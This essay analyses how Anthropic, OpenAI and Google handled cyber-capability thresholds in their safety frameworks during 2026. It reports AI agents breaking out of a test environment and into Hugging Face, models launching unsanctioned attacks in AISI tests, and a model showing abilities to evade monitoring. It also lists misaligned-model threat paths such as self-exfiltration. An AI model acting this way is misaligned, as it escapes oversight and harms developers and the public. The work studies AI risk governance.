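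Anthropic described Cyber Operations as the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Its examples were finding new chains of zero-day exploits, developing complex malware, and running large network intrusions that are hard to detect. This description resembles a threshold, but the promises attached to it were weak. Anthropic could wait until after release to test a model, and it promised only to consider restricting access to models with advanced cyber abilities. It said it aimed to work out the right threshold and safeguards for a later version of its framework.

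Anthropic said it had not yet set a binding threshold for cyber because the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear, and because stronger safeguards might turn out to be unnecessary, "for example, because of the potential use of similar capabilities for defensive purposes". By contrast, a model that helped people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons could greatly increase the number of people able to cause mass harm, and Anthropic saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities".

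### Version 3.0 and after

Anthropic had been aiming for a cyber threshold, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the cyber entry. The new table has four rows: familiar chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, AI systems with the opportunity for serious sabotage, and automated research. It also omits radiological and nuclear weapons, which the earlier table included.

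Anthropic doesn't explain the missing cyber row in the policy or its changelog. The closest it comes is a footnote that defines catastrophic risk as the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Version 1.0 referred to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which a cyberattack could more plausibly cause. Anthropic adds that it wants the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that it handles legal definitions such as California's in separate documents.

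Even if this version had included a row for cyber, it would not have restored the promise of 2023. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

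Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. According to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), the first three revisions clarified the threshold for automated research, gave the company's oversight trust more say over outside reviews, and rewrote the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, three months after the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, and still has no row for cyber.

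Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days if it finds that a model it uses internally poses much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models did. Because of the omission, an internal model that was far better at hacking would not trigger this duty unless that ability also increased one of those risks.

### What Anthropic asked of everyone else

In June 2026, between two of these revisions, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require large developers to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research. It chose these dangers because the potential harm was "severe, difficult to reverse" and because frontier AI might plausibly make it possible soon.

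The proposal would apply to a developer that uses more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. The developer would have to publish its test results, assess each of the four risks at least every six months, and let an independent evaluator examine the assessment. Anthropic left open how to enforce these requirements. Under one option, a government agency could seek fines or a ban on further releases if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe in any of the four areas despite the developer's safeguards.

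Someone would still have to decide what makes a risk "significant", so this isn't a cyber threshold either. But it would oblige every large developer to publish an overall judgement of its cyber risk, which Anthropic's own policy doesn't require. In its second Risk Report, published in August, Anthropic rated the risks from misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, points out that offensive cyber had no chapter and no rating, although it was the biggest cause of change in the document.

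The change came mainly through misalignment risk, which Anthropic raised from "very low" to "low" because of the unsanctioned attacks in AISI's July tests. It did so even though it thought its formal arguments probably still supported "very low". Anthropic gave a similar reason when it released Mythos 5.1. Hacking therefore affected the ratings when a model did it without being asked, but no rating covered the risk that a criminal would ask a model to hack.

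The proposal and the policy differ partly because they define "catastrophic" differently. Anthropic recommended that governments use a definition in line with California's, but in its own policy it uses the word only for something far worse. A $5 billion cyberattack could count as catastrophic under the recommended definition, but probably not under the policy's.

Anthropic can also say that it publishes a lot about cyber elsewhere. For example, it reported a range of cyber results for Mythos 5. In the same document, it assigned the model a formal capability level for chemical and biological weapons, but none for cyber.

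### Google's missing lower tier

Google's case is only partly similar, because it has had cyber thresholds since its first framework in 2024. But it left cyber out of the tracked capability levels it added in April 2026 for harm that is significant but not severe. Most of the AI-assisted attacks described so far, including the extortion one criminal carried out with Claude Code, would belong in a lower cyber tier.

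Google recommends only moderately strong protection against theft for models at its cyber level because defenders may adapt. Anthropic used similar reasoning in 2025, but to put off having a cyber threshold at all.

Relying on adaptation is harder to justify when a model could be stolen. A thief can strip out the model's safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw the stolen copy, so defenders have to adapt as fast as the thief works. The case for adaptation is stronger if other developers are about to release similar models that anyone can download. The theft then gives attackers only a few months' advantage, and very expensive security may not be worth it.

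### Will defence cancel out the harm?

Anthropic had reasonable grounds for this hope in May 2025. Security engineers already used automated tools to find flaws before attackers did, and a software company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day, far faster than anyone can distribute a vaccine. Models were still poor at exploiting flaws, so there seemed to be time to wait.

The results of 2026 weaken the argument but do not refute it. Models did become excellent at finding flaws for defenders, but repairs lagged far behind. Attackers also benefited. Anthropic wrote in September that AI let them work faster and attack more targets with fewer resources. In its study of 832 banned accounts, Anthropic also found that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations.

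These findings also undermine the contrast with weapons. Anthropic argued for a weapons threshold because many more people would be able to do the damage and no improvement in defence would make up for it. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic said in its September report that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. If so, the first reason now applies to cyber too, and the only remaining difference is the hope that better cyber defence will make up for the added danger.

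That hope was not a very good reason to have no threshold. A footnote to version 1.0 of Anthropic's framework had already said that a model could move down to weaker safeguards if biological or cyber defences improved. A developer following that rule sets a threshold first and relaxes it if defenders do well. In version 2.2, Anthropic instead waited to see whether it would need a threshold.

Suppose, for illustration, that unnecessary safeguards would cost $100 million in lost work, and that lacking necessary ones would cost $1 billion in extra damage. To minimise expected cost, a developer should wait to set a threshold only if it is more than about 91% sure that defence will cancel out the harm. The confidence needed to justify waiting would be lower if safeguards cost more, as they might if they stopped defenders from repairing important software. Anthropic's idea of giving vetted users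 wider access was a way to reduce that cost, and the company could have attached it to a threshold.

### Are cyberattacks catastrophic enough?

The idea that Anthropic left cyber out because the harm was too small comes from its definition of catastrophe and from readers of its reports; its policy does not give that reason. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called it "odd, even now" to exclude cyber from the main threats. He said he understood the argument that cyber was not catastrophic enough on its own, but thought a developer had to deal with it in practice.

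History supports this argument, since NotPetya did only about a twentieth of the damage that even a low reading of "hundreds of billions" implies. The 2026 results weaken this argument less than any of the others, because models' abilities rose very quickly but no known attack came close to a global disaster.

But past damage is a limited guide to what much more capable attackers could do. Anthropic has a threshold for novel biological weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19, though no attacker has ever caused that much harm with a biological weapon. There is some reason to treat the two dangers differently, since natural pandemics prove that disease can kill millions and no known cyberattack has done anything comparable. Still, excluding every danger that lacks a precedent would remove most of the entries in Anthropic's table.

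The words "on its own" also exclude catastrophes that hacking would only help to cause. Anthropic's list of ways in which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe includes copying itself out of the company, running unauthorised copies inside it, and planting hidden weaknesses in code. All of these would be much easier for a model that was good at hacking. People could use the same skills to steal a powerful model and remove its protections against making biological weapons. A cyber threshold could therefore reduce other risks even if no cyberattack by itself met Anthropic's definition of catastrophe.

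### Could anyone have specified a level?

By the time version 2.2 took effect, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all published cyber thresholds, so writing one was possible. Those thresholds differed so much that Anthropic could fairly say there was no agreed level, but it didn't need an agreed level to set its own threshold. Its weapons threshold depends on whether a model can "significantly help" someone, which is no more precise than its description of a model that can "significantly enhance" cyberattacks. Anthropic could have used that description as a threshold almost unchanged.

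Choosing the safeguards was probably harder. A filter that blocks detailed questions about nerve agents inconveniences very few customers, but a filter that blocks requests to find software flaws would have required Anthropic to decide which security workers to exempt and what proof they would need. This is a good reason to start with modest safeguards, such as mandatory testing before release, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic committed to none.

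Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced six weeks after removing the Cyber Operations entry, made the problem look easier in hindsight. The model's results in AISI's tests fit the old description closely enough that, if the description had been a threshold, Anthropic would have found it very hard to show that the model was below it. Under version 2.2, a developer that can't show this must treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

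In Version 3.0, Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't specify in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. It instead recommended that developers make a "strong argument" that their models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic could have applied the same standard to cyber without first agreeing on a test score, so the difficulty of specifying a level doesn't explain the missing cyber row.

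### Can attackers get the same help elsewhere?

In 2023, Anthropic rejected one form of this argument. It said it should not relax its safeguards just because other companies' models were equally dangerous, since this could start a "race to the bottom". It now allows such comparisons, which it calls marginal risk analysis. If Anthropic uses one to justify going ahead when the risk from the whole industry is high, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the oversight trust must approve the report.

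An obvious defence of Anthropic's decision to leave out cyber, though Anthropic hasn't given it as its reason, is that attackers in 2025 already had plenty of ordinary hacking tools and could choose between several similar AI models. The argument has become stronger in some ways since then, as GPT-5.5 quickly matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and downloadable models may catch up with Astra during 2027. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a post by a security blogger, says some freely available models, such as GLM 5.3, are already as capable as Mythos 5, but gives no test results to support this.

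A few months can matter a great deal when defenders are using them to repair software. A competitor's model reduces the value of a safeguard only if attackers can use that model for the same purpose, which depends on the competitor's safeguards. If the argument justified having no threshold for cyber, it would also justify having none for biological weapons as soon as another developer released a model that could help make them.

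### Was it the commercial cost?

Some critics suspect a commercial motive. In a forum discussion of an earlier revision, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one critic argued that the chief executive makes the final decision and is "hugely incentivized" to release models because holding them back could endanger the company. Another participant replied that the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy only approve or reject a report arguing that a model has not crossed a threshold. This reply offers little reassurance about cyber, because there is no such report without a cyber threshold.

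The exchange was about the policy as a whole, but the commercial cost of safeguards is probably higher for cyber than for weapons. For example, when the filters on Anthropic's Fable 5 detect cyber work, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, so Fable 5 performs about as well as the older model on these tasks. Programmers and security teams are among the people most likely to pay for a better model.

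Other evidence counts against a purely commercial explanation. Anthropic accepted the cost of those filters and restricted access to Mythos Preview, though no cyber threshold required either. It also proposed a law that could expose it to fines over cyber risk. A company concerned only with sales would probably not have done these things. They fit better with a company that was willing to restrict its models but wanted to decide each case for itself.

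A company can have good reasons for wanting that freedom, especially when it doesn't yet know which safeguards will work. thezvi thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions about what to release. He expects developers to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on an obvious danger even if a model hasn't crossed one. But he wants them to honour their thresholds even when a case seems not to count, because a company in a hurry to release a model will easily find reasons to make an exception.

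## What has a binding threshold changed in practice?

Of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, only OpenAI is known to have had a model reach its cyber threshold. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was still below the company's threshold, and Anthropic had no cyber threshold. The evidence on what a binding threshold does therefore comes mostly from one company in one year. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in the middle of that year.

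### What High changed

In November 2025, OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be below its High threshold but expected a model to cross it soon. In December, it said it was planning as though each new model could reach High. This follows from its framework, in which OpenAI promises to begin work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but treated it as if it did. Paying ChatGPT users could use the model for everyday programming. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI held back full access through its API, which lets customers run a model automatically and at scale, and limited riskier cyber work to vetted professionals. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* adds that automatic filters sent suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking. These measures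 suit the definition of High fairly well, because restricting the API is an obvious response if the danger is scale.

The High threshold also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, and OpenAI did less to meet this requirement. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had skipped these safeguards. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI replied that the safeguards apply only to a model that can also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. OpenAI called its wording of the requirement ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model.

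The wording mostly favours the critics. In the framework's table, the phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" is in the column that explains the risk, and the column of required safeguards has no such condition. However, an appendix lists "lack of autonomous capability" as one way to show that a model is safe enough, so OpenAI could have met the requirement that way. It said its tests and internal experts agreed that the model lacked autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test. In the same launch, OpenAI treated doubt about the model's hacking ability as a reason for more safeguards, but accepted fewer safeguards despite doubt about its autonomy.

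California's SB 53 made the dispute more serious because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Breaking a voluntary promise could now lead to millions of dollars in fines. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and the state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, pointed out that the law requires little, since companies choose their own plans and can change them. A company that promises more therefore takes on a legal risk that a company with a vaguer policy avoids.

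By July, the High threshold had been in force for five months. It had changed what customers could do more than what OpenAI did in its own tests. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but the agents in the test ran without them.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

Soon after the breach, outside experts argued that OpenAI's models had already reached the Critical threshold. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode asked whether OpenAI disputed that designation and what safeguards it planned. Johnston thought a plain reading put the models over the threshold, but he saw room for argument because Critical requires exploits "of all severity levels", and the breach might not have involved the most severe kind, such as one that gives control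 of an operating system's core.

OpenAI did not answer the question directly. On 7 August, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It did not separately mention the unreleased model that had also taken part in the breach. The news in the post was about Astra, a different model.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's view of Astra | What OpenAI did |
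|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Could not rule out Critical | Paused internal Astra work that did not meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | Might be Critical | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Not yet formally designated | Restarted a large training run |
| 1 September | Critical | Announced the designation and limits on access to cyber functions |
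| 3 September | Critical | Began the release |

The paused training was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

The threshold probably didn't cause most of that pause. In the week of 7 August, OpenAI staff told a security conference that the company was already slowing its testing while it improved its security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). *Path to Astra* also says the two-week pause came after the Hugging Face breach and was meant to make the training systems more secure. But OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident, so its explanations don't quite agree.

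The threshold's effect is easier to see in the monitoring. OpenAI required its new monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in training or tests. Because of the 7 August finding, it extended this to every use of Astra with tools, including ordinary work by its staff. It also required its strictest security for Astra. OpenAI estimated that the extra monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The threshold therefore changed OpenAI's conduct, though much less than a pause in training would have.

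### Did OpenAI halt development?

OpenAI's framework says to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards and security standards for that level. If this means stopping all work on the model, OpenAI did not do so with Astra. *Path to Astra* says the company delayed "parts of" the model's development, paused certain training and then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On 18 August, some Astra training and tests were running because they met the new requirements, while many other workloads were still paused.

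OpenAI could defend this in two ways. First, it could say that the duty begins only when a model has reached Critical, and it did not announce that Astra had until 1 September. Forlini reported on 18 August that Astra had met the threshold, but OpenAI had written only that it "may" have. Second, for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, the framework asks for additional safeguards during development but doesn't explicitly require a halt. Still, OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it couldn't rule High out. Applying the same rule to Astra would have started the halt on 7 August.

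The better defence depends on the word "specified". The halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified its standards, even if it hasn't yet put them into practice. On 7 August, OpenAI was already pausing work that fell short of its strengthened requirements, so it might argue that it had specified them by then and that the halt was over almost as soon as it began. This reading is plausible, but it makes the clause far weaker than it sounds, because a company can write a standard very quickly. OpenAI's decision to pause only the non-compliant work fits much better with a separate clause that requires adequate safeguards during development.

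The published documents don't settle the matter. The framework's appendix describes safeguards for High but not for Critical. *Path to Astra* doesn't mention the halt clause or say when the new safeguards became the standard. It concludes that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which is also the test for releasing a High model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had objected to this phrase because it would fit any dangerous level of capability.

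OpenAI thus partly followed the purpose of the clause, at considerable cost, but decided for itself which work could continue. The large training run for future versions of the model had resumed four days before OpenAI designated Astra as Critical.

### What Critical meant for users

OpenAI restricted what most users could do with Astra more than who could use it. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code that shows a flaw can be exploited. With the access given to vetted defenders under the Daybreak Blue program, Astra completed 92%. Even with that access, it fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests.

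Astra also refused 91.5% of requests in a test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's training), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve jailbreaks still worked on Astra, although OpenAI has further filters that might catch them.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. ChatGPT users may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task running through the API stops.

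### Anthropic's restrictions without a threshold

In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected users, although its safety framework had no cyber threshold and did not require the limit. OpenAI, which did have a cyber threshold, launched GPT-5.5 the same month with safeguards for a model below Critical. GPT-5.5 closely matched Mythos Preview on cyber tests, but OpenAI restricted access to it less.

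Anthropic's small launch counts against the idea that a developer will restrict a dangerous model only if a rule obliges it to, though Anthropic might also have had other reasons for it, such as limited computing power. The launch doesn't show that thresholds are useless, because a threshold sets a minimum and a developer can always do more.

In June, Anthropic released what Axios calls a safer version of Mythos, presumably Fable 5. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with it. Fable 5's filters pass cyber work to an older model, as OpenAI's had done in February. The two companies therefore chose nearly the same safeguard, though only one was acting under a threshold.

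On August 14, Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Four days later, OpenAI announced its pause. The threshold may not explain why the companies diverged, because they had also had different accidents. Anthropic's models had internet access by mistake, while OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environment, which gave OpenAI a more urgent reason to rebuild its systems regardless of what its framework required.

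### Google's early warning

Google's threshold has been harder to learn from. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an outside comparison of developers' testing, describes a Google model that crossed the alert threshold for cyber uplift but did not reach the critical level. Google tested the model's autonomy with capture-the-flag challenges and its uplift with eight challenges covering reconnaissance, making and using tools, and operational security. Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, and its existing safeguards stayed in place, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

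An alert threshold is a good idea because it gives a developer time to prepare. But Google and OpenAI drew opposite conclusions from their warnings. OpenAI was unsure about GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High, whereas Google concluded that the models that triggered its alert were still below the critical level.

Google may well have had good evidence for this. For example, Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro with a cost analysis like that of Rodriguez and colleagues, which matches the wording of Google's threshold more closely than a puzzle score does. Still, the two cases show that a threshold's effect depends partly on what the developer does when the evidence is unclear.

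Google also restricted initial access to its later model Gemini 4 Argon. Like the limited release of Mythos Preview, this shows caution but doesn't by itself show that the model had reached a threshold.

### Disclosure and who could check

Three companies are too few to show how much a threshold changes behaviour, especially when all of them were under public pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused. If he is right, OpenAI might have paused even without a framework.

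The difference in disclosure is clearer. OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and it told the public the next day. It had published a definition of Critical, so outsiders knew roughly what the announcement meant and what was supposed to follow. The same definition let Calvin and Johnston ask a precise question in July, though OpenAI didn't answer it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no cyber threshold, so a critic could say it should have had one but could not ask whether Mythos 5 had crossed it.

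At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, but the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and can act without the group. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. The company keeps its full report on Astra's safeguards internal, so the public has only a summary to check.

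Outside testers examined Astra before its release, but their findings were only advisory. Irregular's results gave OpenAI outside evidence on hacking. AISI examined whether Astra could hide its intentions from the monitoring that OpenAI's safeguards partly depend on. It found abilities that could help the model evade monitoring, but it had little time and could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent. OpenAI released the model anyway, relying on its own tests and several layers of safeguards. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause and argued that pacing means developers giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, but OpenAI decided how much time was enough for Astra.
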